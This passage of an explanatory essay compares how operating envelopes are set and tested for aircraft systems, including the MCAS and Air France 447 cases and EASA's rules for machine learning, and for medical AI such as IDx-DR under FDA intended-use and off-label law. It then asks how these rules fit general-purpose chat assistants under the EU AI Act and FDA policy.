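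Camera images also have no quantity comparable to dynamic pressure. Engineers don't know which few quantities determine the model's answer, so they can't say which other images a successful test represents.

The biggest difference is in comparing the test result with a prediction. Checking a learned model's answer against the correct one is like noting that the aircraft survived at 360 knots. To justify the next step, the tester would need a separate theory of how the model works that had predicted its behaviour in advance. Statistics can predict the model's average error on new cases drawn in the same way as the test cases, but that average is a weak guide to any particular case.

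Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, examined 45 small neural networks built for a prototype system that tells drones how to avoid other aircraft. Each network had only five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and 300 artificial neurons. They could prove some statements for every input within a given range, which is a stronger guarantee than flight tests provide. But some of the checks took hours even for networks this small, and nobody can define "every image that contains a runway" with such simple ranges.

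### Failure-rate targets

The argument from physics works best for structures. For systems such as sensors and flight computers, regulators limit how often a failure may occur according to its worst effect:

| Worst effect of the failure | Highest average rate per flight hour | Usual assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| Major, such as a large increase in the crew's workload | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous, such as serious injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
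| Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |

The last target came from accident records. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate among them, which allowed each failure about once per billion flight hours.

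Flight tests can't demonstrate rates this low, as Butler and Finelli calculated. Part 21 requires 150 hours of flying to check that an aircraft works reliably, or 300 if it has a new type of turbine engine. By the 3/*p* bound, 300 hours without a failure shows only that the rate is below about one in 100 hours. Engineers instead estimate hardware failure rates by combining the rates of individual parts. For software, they follow a development process whose strictness depends on the assurance level. At level A, they trace each requirement to the code that implements it and test every condition that affects a decision in the code.

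These checks reveal little about a learned model. A network mostly performs the same arithmetic on every input, so a single image can run nearly every line of its code, and no line corresponds to a requirement such as "recognise a closed runway".

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in 2012.

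The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a reduced mode. In normal mode, the computers stop a pilot from stalling the aircraft by raising its nose too far, but that protection depended on the airspeed readings and was lost when they failed. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and stalled. The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, but the crew didn't recognise the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

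The stall warning, which was meant to detect an exit from the flight envelope, also failed when the crew most needed it, because it worked only within a limited range of measured airspeeds. When the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the readings of the wing's angle to the airflow as invalid, and the warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

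The aircraft was within its permitted speeds and altitudes when the probes froze. The BEA found that the probes' certification tests didn't represent icing conditions at high altitude, so the aircraft's envelope included conditions its probes hadn't been properly tested for. The FAA added ice crystals to its icing rules in 2014. The two co-pilots also had no training in flying manually at high altitude with unreliable airspeed, which they had to do once the automation disengaged.

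### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high. Boeing added software called MCAS, which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS was originally designed for high-speed manoeuvres and could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. During flight testing, Boeing extended it to lower speeds, where it could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. It acted on the reading from a single sensor.

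False sensor readings caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing had classified an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". It assumed that pilots would recognise the tail's movement, counter it and, if necessary, switch off the motor. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would. But Boeing hadn't simulated a failed sensor, which would also have set off a stall warning and alerts about speed and height. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic.

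Safety depended heavily on that assumption. If MCAS activated wrongly once in 100,000 hours, the limit for a major failure, crews could fail to cope with no more than one in 10,000 activations without exceeding the limit for a catastrophic failure. Investigators identified three flights with the fault. On one of them, flown by the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed, the crew switched off the motor and landed safely.

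Boeing treated a test that produced one symptom as evidence about a failure that produces several. Engineers can often extrapolate this way with a wing, because theory relates one load to another. No comparable theory predicted how a pilot's response to a moving tail would change amid three other alarms. The FAA let the aircraft return to service in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors, act only once for each event, and never move the tail so far that the pilots can't counter it.

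### Machine learning in aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has the most developed proposals for learned components. Its March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, covers systems that assist people or act under their full oversight. The paper distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the ODD of the learned component, a term taken from the car industry. The ODD is more detailed than the system's domain because engineers use it to choose training data and to monitor the data that arrives in flight.

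An aircraft may be able to land by day or night even though the learned component that finds the runway in its camera images has an ODD that permits only daylight. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, list altitude, lighting, rain, snow, fog and a geographic boundary as possible ODD parameters, and give 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. as an example of a time limit. For cars, engineers usually develop an ODD from driving scenarios. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Escorihuela, 2023) instead starts from the parameters and the kinds of data that the component may receive.

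A developer following the concept paper has to show that the data represents the ODD and that the model performs well enough on data it hasn't seen. There is little agreement on how to do this. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that regulators have issued no guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting the objectives. EASA warned that current technology might not meet some of these objectives.

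So EASA also limits the harm a learned component could do. It said it would initially accept no component with items at assurance level A or B, which keeps learned models out of functions whose failure would normally be hazardous or catastrophic. For models trained without labelled examples, it would accept only level D, the level for failures with minor effects. In September 2026, EASA (2026) made a similar distinction for AI tools used by aviation companies. A tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently checks its output, but a company that relies on the output without such a check should have the tool qualified.

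None of this is binding yet. EASA published its first regulatory proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, with general specifications for trustworthy AI that correspond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, a second proposal applying these specifications to particular areas of aviation was due in 2026. The first proposal leaves generative AI, which includes chat assistants, for later. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had yet to publish its responses.

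In June EASA (2026) also released a draft third issue of the concept paper. It extends the paper to cover models that learn by trial and error, and advanced automation in which the human user may not be present during the operation. Consultation on the draft ended on 12 August.

The industry standard is late as well. SAE International and EUROCAE, which writes standards for aviation equipment, are preparing it under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls it the first international standard for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment. The committee's August 2025 slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. The committee plans to publish supporting documents in June 2027,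 covering use cases and learning by trial and error.

EASA's 2024 guidance applies only to models that stay fixed after approval. A runway detector could not keep learning from each landing, because the model in use would no longer be the one EASA had assessed. Its maker could collect images during service and train a new version, but would then need approval for the change. Medical regulators can approve some such changes in advance.

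## Intended use and off-label use of medical devices

In the United States, a doctor who uses a medical device outside its approved use usually isn't breaking the law, unlike a pilot who exceeds a limit in the flight manual. Most of the legal limits apply to the company that sells the device, so doctors can lawfully use it well beyond the conditions its maker tested.

### How the law fixes a device's envelope

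The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. Its regulation *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR, 2021) defines intended use as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the labelling. FDA can infer that intent from labels, advertisements and salespeople's statements, as well as the device's design and how the company sells it. If a company labels a program that reads eye photographs "for teaching only" but sells it to clinics with a template for referral letters, FDA could conclude that the program's intended use is diagnosis.

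The indications for use are more specific. They name the disease or condition and the patients the device is for. The rest of the labelling gives instructions, warnings and exclusions.

Before a device goes on sale, FDA typically determines its intended use from the maker's submission, especially the draft labelling, according to FDA Law Blog's *Proposed Changes to the Device Intended Use Regulation* (2017). Once the device is on sale, FDA can consider much wider evidence, so a company can change the device's intended use just by advertising it differently.

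The maker has to provide evidence for the uses it claims. The riskiest devices need premarket approval. Most others that need review go through a process called 510(k), in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new kind of device with moderate risk can take a third route, De Novo, in which FDA also writes the rules for later devices of that kind.

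In the European Union, Regulation 2017/745 defines a device's "intended purpose" by what the maker states on the label, in the instructions, in promotional material and in its clinical evaluation. Unlike the American definition, it doesn't mention the device's design or the circumstances of its sale.

### IDx-DR

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes, and it can cause blindness if not treated in time. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the eye for the condition without a doctor reading the images. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI system the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine.

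The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, sells the program as LumineticsCore. The table combines Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use* (as it stood in July 2026), FDA's decision summary (reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*), and the outputs listed in a later clearance.

| Part of the envelope | Limit |
|---|---|
| Patients | Aged 22 or over, with diagnosed diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy |
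| Main exclusions | Pregnancy, symptoms such as blurred vision, earlier laser treatment, injections or surgery for the retina |
| Camera | Topcon NW400 |
| User and setting | Health care providers in primary care clinics |
| Output | Refer to an eye specialist, rescreen in 12 months, or image quality insufficient |

The program can enforce only a small part of this. It receives only the photographs, so clinic staff have to check whether the patient is pregnant or has had laser treatment. A separate model inside the program checks the photographs, and the program gives no diagnosis if they aren't good enough. The staff must then retest the patient or refer them to a specialist, which works like an automated car's fallback.

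The FDA based its decision on a trial that closely matched these limits. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care clinics. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed eyes before and had four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, stereoscopic images of the same eyes with a different camera, and a specialist reading centre graded them without seeing the program's results.

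The researchers could fully analyse 819 patients:

| | Program detected disease | Program did not |
|---|---|---|
| **More than mild retinopathy** | 173 | 25 |
| **Mild or none** | 65 | 556 |

The program caught 87.4% of patients with the disease (sensitivity, 173 ÷ 198) and correctly cleared 89.5% of those without it (specificity, 556 ÷ 621). The researchers had recruited extra patients with poorly controlled blood sugar to find more disease. After correcting for this, they reported 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, above the targets of 85% and 82.5% they had discussed with the FDA.

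The program gave no result for another 33 patients because their images were too poor, and ten of those patients had the disease. A clinic that treated "insufficient quality" as a pass would have missed those ten cases.

A nearly identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. At that rate it would have missed about 6 of the 198 diseased patients in the trial instead of 25. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to photographs taken by novices and to a tougher comparison, in which the reading centre saw more than twice as much of the retina. A trial on laboratory images would have been good evidence for using the device on such images, but no clinic intended to use it that way.

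Even when the program is used as labeled, the share of its positive results that are correct depends on how common the disease is among the patients tested. About a quarter of the trial's patients had the disease, and 73% of the positive results were correct. If only 5% had the disease, with the same sensitivity and specificity, about 33% would be correct.

### Later evidence from clinics

Clinics elsewhere have found quite different accuracy. The Dutch figures below come from the review *Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy*. The last row is from *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software*, with specificity calculated from its counts.

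| Patients | Sensitivity | Specificity | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| US trial, 2018 | 87.2% | 90.7% | Reading centre, wider stereoscopic images |
| Dutch patients with type 2 diabetes | 91% | 84% | Three specialists, EURODIAB criteria |
| The same Dutch patients | 68% | 86% | Three specialists, ICDR criteria |
| 758 patients in a comparison of two programs | 99.3% | 69% | Consensus of graders |

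The two Dutch rows differ only in the grading scale the specialists used, yet sensitivity falls by 23 points. An envelope for a diagnostic device therefore has to specify what counts as the disease as well as which patients and cameras are allowed.

In *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice*, two retina specialists agreed with all 795 of the program's negative results. The 3/*p* calculation therefore puts the rate of wrong negatives below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. In the American trial, the rate was 4.3% (25 ÷ 581). The two studies had different patients, but they also checked the results differently. The two specialists looked at the program's own images, so they could not have seen damage outside the frame.

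The most discouraging result comes from *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026), which reported that only 555 of 875 patients (63.4%) at a German diabetes hospital got a diagnosis from the program. Staff couldn't photograph 92 of the others, and the program rejected the images of the remaining 228.

Much of this use would have been outside the American label. The patients were aged 8 to 92, many already had eye disease, and staff used a second type of camera for some of them. The researchers also ruled out pupil-widening drops and repeat photographs, to imitate a busy clinic. In the American trial, where staff could use drops and retake photographs, 96.1% of patients got a result, but only 64.7% completed the photographs at the first attempt. The first-attempt figure is close to the German one, so the difference may be due more to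 how staff took the pictures than to how the program analyzed them.

### What a doctor may do and a maker may not

Clinicians may legally use devices off-label. Section 1006 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets them prescribe or use any legally marketed device for any condition, within a legitimate relationship with the patient. Congress wanted FDA to regulate products, not the practice of medicine.

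A paediatrician may therefore use LumineticsCore on a 15-year-old with diabetes. But if the company's salespeople promoted it to children's clinics, FDA could treat their pitch as evidence of a new intended use. The company would then be selling a device without authorisation or adequate directions for that use, which is illegal.

Informing people about an off-label use is hard to distinguish from promoting it. FDA guidance from January 2025 lets companies share sound scientific publications about unapproved uses with health care providers, if they include certain disclosures. In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), a federal appeals court overturned a drug salesman's conviction on free speech grounds, because the government had prosecuted him for promoting an off-label use but had not shown that his statements were false.

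For years it was also unclear whether a company could get into trouble just for knowing about off-label use. In 2015, FDA proposed removing the wording about knowledge from its regulation, but in 2017 it kept the wording in an arguably stronger form. FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* (2021), by a law firm that represents manufacturers, describes the "firestorm" that followed. Under FDA's *Regulations Regarding "Intended Uses"* (2021), the agency no longer treats a company as intending an unapproved use solely because it knows that health care providers use an authorised device that way.

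The change matters for safety because makers need to find out how people use their products. If learning that paediatricians used LumineticsCore were enough to make selling it illegal, the company would have a strong reason not to ask how its product was used.

### Who answers for the result

The clinician has to judge whether off-label use makes sense for a particular patient, and can be sued for negligence if the decision falls below accepted professional standards. Off-label use isn't negligent in itself, but it can count against the clinician in court.

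The patient may find it hard to get compensation from the maker. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a doctor inflated a balloon catheter to 10 atmospheres inside a patient's artery, although the label set a limit of 8 and advised against using it in arteries like the patient's. The catheter burst. The US Supreme Court held that FDA's premarket approval barred the patient's state-law claims about the catheter's design and labelling. The decision depended on the approval, not on the off-label use. In 1996 the Court had allowed similar claims over a device that FDA had cleared through the 510(k) route, which IDx-DR's later versions also took.

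*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the maker of IDx-DR, not the clinician, assumes contractual liability, and calls this arrangement exceptional. Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company, argued with two co-authors in 2020 that the creators of autonomous AI should be liable for its diagnoses when clinicians use it properly and on-label. On that principle, a paediatrician who used IDx-DR off-label on a 15-year-old would assume the liability without being able to inspect the program's reasoning.

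Often no one is required to study whether a device works for an off-label use. Makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and FDA can order follow-up studies of some devices, including those it expects to have significant use in children. Otherwise, trials are voluntary. A maker may have little to gain from one if doctors already use the device off-label, because a good result might add few sales and a bad one could end the existing off-label sales.

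Injury reports are also a poor way to find screening software's mistakes. In May 2026, FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* record for retinal diagnostic software covered three makers and listed one adverse event, a 2025 report of glaucoma and raised eye pressure with no maker named. A patient with missed retinopathy goes home with a normal result and may not lose any sight for years, by which time few people would think to report the software.

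### What drug and device studies show

Most evidence on off-label use concerns drugs. In *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006) examined 2001 US data on 160 common drugs. About 21% of uses were off-label, and 73% of those had little or no scientific support.

Eguale and colleagues looked at harm in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population* (2016). They followed 46,021 patients in Quebec who started more than 150,000 prescriptions, using an electronic record in which doctors gave the reason for each prescription and for stopping or changing it. The hazard ratio compares the rate of adverse events with on-label use, after adjusting for differences between patients and drugs:

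| Use | Adverse events per 10,000 person-months | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| On-label | 12.5 | 1 |
| All off-label | 19.7 | 1.44 (1.30–1.60) |
| Off-label without strong evidence | 21.7 | 1.54 (1.37–1.72) |
| Off-label with strong evidence | Not shown | 1.10 (0.88–1.38) |

The quality of the evidence for a use seems to have mattered more than whether the use was on the label. Off-label use with strong evidence was not measurably riskier than on-label use, though the interval includes a 38% higher risk. Doctors may also have chosen unsupported uses for patients who were harder to treat, a difference the researchers couldn't adjust for.

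Drugs are only a proxy for devices, and an even weaker one for diagnostic software. A drug can directly harm the person who takes it, often soon afterward, while diagnostic software does harm through the decisions people make based on its output.

There is less evidence on devices, and the findings depend heavily on the device. Marroquin and colleagues (2008) studied 6,551 patients with stents, small tubes that hold a coronary artery open. Nearly half of those with drug-coated stents had received them off-label. Among off-label patients, those with drug-coated stents had no higher adjusted risk of death or heart attack after a year than those with bare metal stents, and fewer needed another procedure. This was reassuring about using drug-coated rather than bare metal stents off-label, but it did not show whether a stent was the right treatment.

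Off-label use had worse results with a protein that helps bone grow, which FDA regulates together with its carrier as a device. FDA had approved it for fusing bones in the lower spine, but surgeons also used it in the neck. In 2008 the agency warned that it had received at least 38 reports over four years of complications from use in the neck, including swelling that pressed on the airway. The same swelling would have been much less dangerous in the lower back.

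### The case for off-label use and the case of children

Some patients have no approved option. Makers run few trials in children, because the market is small and children of different ages can need different sizes of device. Sutherell, Hirsch and Beekman (2010) reviewed three years of device-based heart procedures at a children's hospital in Cincinnati and found off-label use in nearly two-thirds of the patients. A strict ban on off-label use would have left many of them with open surgery or no treatment. Labels also lag behind research, because makers have to apply to change them.

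Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) tested IDx-DR beyond its label, which is rare for an AI device. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, they randomly assigned 164 patients aged 8 to 21 to an immediate test with the device or the usual referral to an eye specialist. All 81 patients in the first group completed their eye exam, compared with 18 of 82 in the second (the researchers excluded one patient). Abràmoff co-wrote the paper.

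The program flagged 25 of the 81 patients. Compared with a retina specialist's review of the images, it had 100% sensitivity and 78.9% specificity, which implies that about 15 of the 25 alarms were false. An earlier study by the same group found 85.7% sensitivity and 79.3% specificity in young people. In that study, the program caught about the same share of cases as it does in adults but raised false alarms more than twice as often.

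The 2018 trial gave a hint of this, since specificity was higher in patients over 65. Abràmoff and colleagues suggested that younger people more often have a shiny membrane over the retina, which the program can mistake for a sign of disease. If they are right, a doctor could have predicted more false alarms in children before testing any. IDx-DR partly allows such predictions because its makers built it from separate detectors for known signs of disease.

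For a 15-year-old who would otherwise probably miss the exam, a test with many false alarms may well be worth having. But the researchers were running a trial, with consent and a plan to follow up with patients. A clinic that used the program on children without recording the results would take the same risk and add nothing to what doctors know. More than two years after the trial was published, the program's label still covered only patients aged 22 and older.

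### Approving changes in advance

A maker changing an authorised device may need a new review even if the intended use stays the same. In 2021, FDA cleared a new user workflow for IDx-DR after usability tests; Innolitics recorded no new clinical data for that clearance. A change to the model that checks image quality required more evidence. The company's submission for that change was dated September 2021, and FDA cleared it in June 2022.

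For that clearance, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, the company ran the old and new versions on data from 850 participants in the 2018 trial. Sensitivity and specificity each rose by about half a percentage point or less. The share of patients who got a result fell from 96.35% to 95.18%, which means about ten more people got no result.

Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) lists 86 authorisations of AI devices in one quarter. Reviewing each later update to these devices separately would take a lot of work and could delay improvements.

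Since December 2022, US law has allowed FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The maker specifies its future changes in advance, and can then make them without a new submission if it follows the plan. FDA's final guidance for AI devices, issued in December 2024, recommends that a plan contain:

- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the new version
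- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes

Suppose IDx-DR's maker wanted to add a second camera this way. The plan might require the company to photograph 800 patients with both cameras, at clinics that hadn't supplied training images, and to show that sensitivity stayed above 85% and specificity above 82.5%. The company could then update the label and release the new version. If the new version failed the test, only the old camera would be permitted.

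In practice, the company ran a new study for a handheld camera that takes one image per eye and covers less of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the study, which was designed with FDA's input and enrolled patients at eight clinics in 2023. In May 2026, FDA still listed only two clearances for the company in this category, both for earlier updates.

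A plan needs to limit repeated attempts as well as set a pass mark. If an inferior version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the maker tries ten such versions on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Developers can also gradually fit the program to the test images if they reuse them. In its guidance, FDA therefore asks makers to explain how they will keep test data separate from training data.

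FDA also recommends that planned changes keep the device within its intended use. A plan could cover a new camera or better accuracy in a group of patients the label already covers. Detecting glaucoma from the same photographs would need a new submission, even if the program did it well.

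## Applying intended-use rules to general-purpose AI

IDx-DR's maker would need a new FDA submission before its program could look for glaucoma in the photographs it already analyses. Anyone can upload a similar photograph to a chat assistant and ask about any eye disease, even if the assistant's developer has never submitted anything to the FDA. The two cases differ mainly in what the companies have claimed about their products.

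### When the maker declares no specific use

Suppose two companies sell the same image-reading model. One sells it to clinics for detecting diabetic retinopathy. The other puts it in a chat assistant and describes the product as a helper for everyday questions. Under rules based on declared use, their obligations differ at every step:

| | "Detects diabetic retinopathy" | "Helps with everyday questions" |
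|---|---|---|
| Evidence before release | A trial in the patients named on the label | None for this use |
| Use on a 15-year-old | Off-label if the label starts at 22 | Not off-label, since no label gives an age |
| Missing 30% of cases | Below the stated accuracy | No stated accuracy to fall below |
| Adding glaucoma | A new submission | No submission |

The model makes the same mistakes in both products, but the company that claimed less has to provide less evidence, which gives it a reason to keep its claims vague.

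Regulators could instead treat a product with no stated limits as intended for everything it can do, including risky uses. The writer of an ODD must similarly decide whether it includes conditions the document doesn't mention. American device law mostly doesn't regulate a product if its maker claims no medical use, while draft EU guidance on AI treats a broad description as covering high-risk uses.

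### How the EU AI Act treats a general purpose

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI, places its heaviest duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems, who are usually the companies that develop them and put them on the market. Some systems are high-risk because they are regulated products, or safety components of them, that need outside assessment. Others are high-risk because their intended purpose falls within a listed area, such as employment, education or access to essential services. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it for its intended purpose.

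The European Commission's *Article 3* gives the Act's definitions, which in plain terms are:

- **Intended purpose:** the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation
- **Reasonably foreseeable misuse:** use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems
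- **General-purpose AI model:** a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many products
- **General-purpose AI system:** a system based on such a model that can serve a variety of purposes

Misuse is defined relative to the intended purpose, so if the purpose is to help with anything, almost no use counts as misuse. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, criticised the original proposal for relying so heavily on intended purpose, which they considered a poor fit for general-purpose systems. Lawmakers later added a chapter on general-purpose models but kept the purpose-based test for systems.

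An employer who uses a chat assistant to rank job applications is putting it to a high-risk use. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), the employer would have to manage the system's risks, write detailed technical documentation, declare that the system conforms to the AI Act, give it a CE mark and register it in an EU database.

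The developer then stops being the provider of that system but still has to help the employer. Amendments in force since July 2026 specify that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The developer does not have to provide this help if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that users of tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot choose the specific use and so define the intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) put more responsibility on the developer. Under the draft, a system is high-risk from the start if its developer presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Forbidding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough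 if the developer's examples or marketing promote them.

Together, the draft and Article 25 seem to give three outcomes for the employer's ranking of applicants:

| How the developer presents the system | Who has the provider's duties | Must the developer help? |
|---|---|---|
| For almost anything, with no consistent exclusions | The developer | It is already the provider |
| For a narrow purpose such as translation, with no ban on changing it | The employer | Yes |
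| With high-risk uses clearly and consistently excluded | The employer | No |

A developer that excludes high-risk uses therefore avoids both the provider's duties and the duty to help. An employer that ignores the exclusion has to document a model it didn't build, with no right under Article 25 to the developer's documents. This should deter employers who know the rule. But the guidelines are only a draft, and even the final version won't bind the courts.

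The listed areas also leave out much of what worries people about chat assistants. A private person's question about a rash or a will falls under none of them. An assistant that gives medical advice would more likely become high-risk as a medical device, and whether it counts as one under EU device law again depends on what its maker claims.

### Duties on the model, and the dates

CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that the Act's duties on general-purpose models apply whatever the purpose, and that different companies may provide the model and the system. The developer of a model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for society-wide risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

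The documentation has to include the model's intended tasks and acceptable use policy, so the developer writes down something like an envelope. But the developer doesn't have to show that the model performs each task well, and could probably meet all these duties without testing whether the model ranks job applicants fairly.

The amendments postponed the rules on high-risk systems. The dates below are from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

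| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans added by the amendments |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk systems in the listed areas |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in regulated products |

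The provider's duties therefore don't apply to the employer until December 2027. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards for meeting those duties weren't ready. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

### American policy on health chat assistants

In the United States, software is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. In January 2026 FDA revised two guidance documents on software and other products that aren't medical devices or that it chooses not to regulate as such. The agency's commissioner presented the revisions as promoting AI innovation, but *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that neither document specifically mentions AI and that FDA issued both without seeking public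 comment.

FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) covers low-risk products that encourage a healthy lifestyle. A program can promote sleep or exercise, and can claim that relaxation techniques may help people live well with migraine. A program falls outside the policy if its advertising, interface or functions include treatment guidance or prompts to take a specific clinical action. The list of disqualifying features also includes references to specific diseases. Read literally, that would rule out FDA's own migraine example, so the list may be aimed mainly at products that measure something in the body.

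A chat assistant can easily cross this boundary. If a user asks for help with headaches, advice to sleep more and drink less coffee is general wellness. If the user then asks how much ibuprofen to take, the answer is treatment guidance.

The other document, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains when software that supports medical decisions is not a device. It has to meet four conditions:

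- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
- It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

An assistant for the public fails the third condition because patients aren't health care professionals. If it assesses a phone photograph of a mole, it also fails the first, because FDA counts any image analysed for a medical purpose as a medical image.

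But a general assistant doesn't become a device by failing these conditions. The conditions matter only for software that would otherwise be a device, and a developer that claims no medical use can argue that its assistant isn't one. FDA could still infer a medical purpose from the assistant's design or advertising, as it can for any product.

FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, has met twice on generative AI. In November 2024 it discussed how to evaluate and monitor devices that use generative AI throughout their life cycle, and in November 2025 it discussed such devices for mental health. At the second meeting, FDA asked members to consider a hypothetical therapy program for adults diagnosed with depression by a doctor, then asked what would change if the program were available without a prescription or if children used it. Each change widened one part of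 the program's deployment envelope, and FDA could pose these questions only because the program had a defined envelope from the start.

In August 2026 FDA published a discussion paper on regulating devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency recognises that open-ended inputs and variable outputs make a product's intended use harder to confine, and that a conversation can move from giving information to directing action. It is considering testing devices over whole, realistic conversations. The discussion paper outlines a way to rank risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards.

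The FDA paper sets no requirements. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper covers only products that already meet the legal definition of a device, so it doesn't settle when a general assistant becomes one. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asked FDA to keep software that doesn't meet that definition out of the framework too. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reported that the agency received hundreds of comments. The head of its digital health centre has said that formal guidance is the goal, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

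Companies with specific medical products are already working with the FDA. In 2026, the agency gave two generative AI tools, from Cognita and Aidoc, a designation meant to speed up their review. Both tools draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to check. But a patient can put the same X-ray into a chat assistant and get an interpretation no radiologist has checked.

### Usage policies as envelopes

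A developer's usage policy is the nearest thing most chat assistants have to a declared envelope, but it restricts what customers may do, while an ODD restricts where the maker's system may operate. The developer also usually doesn't publish evidence that the assistant is safe for each use the policy allows.

OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 barred customers from using its services to give tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, without involving a suitable licensed professional. In January 2026 the company launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical records and offers help with understanding test results and preparing for appointments. OpenAI said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

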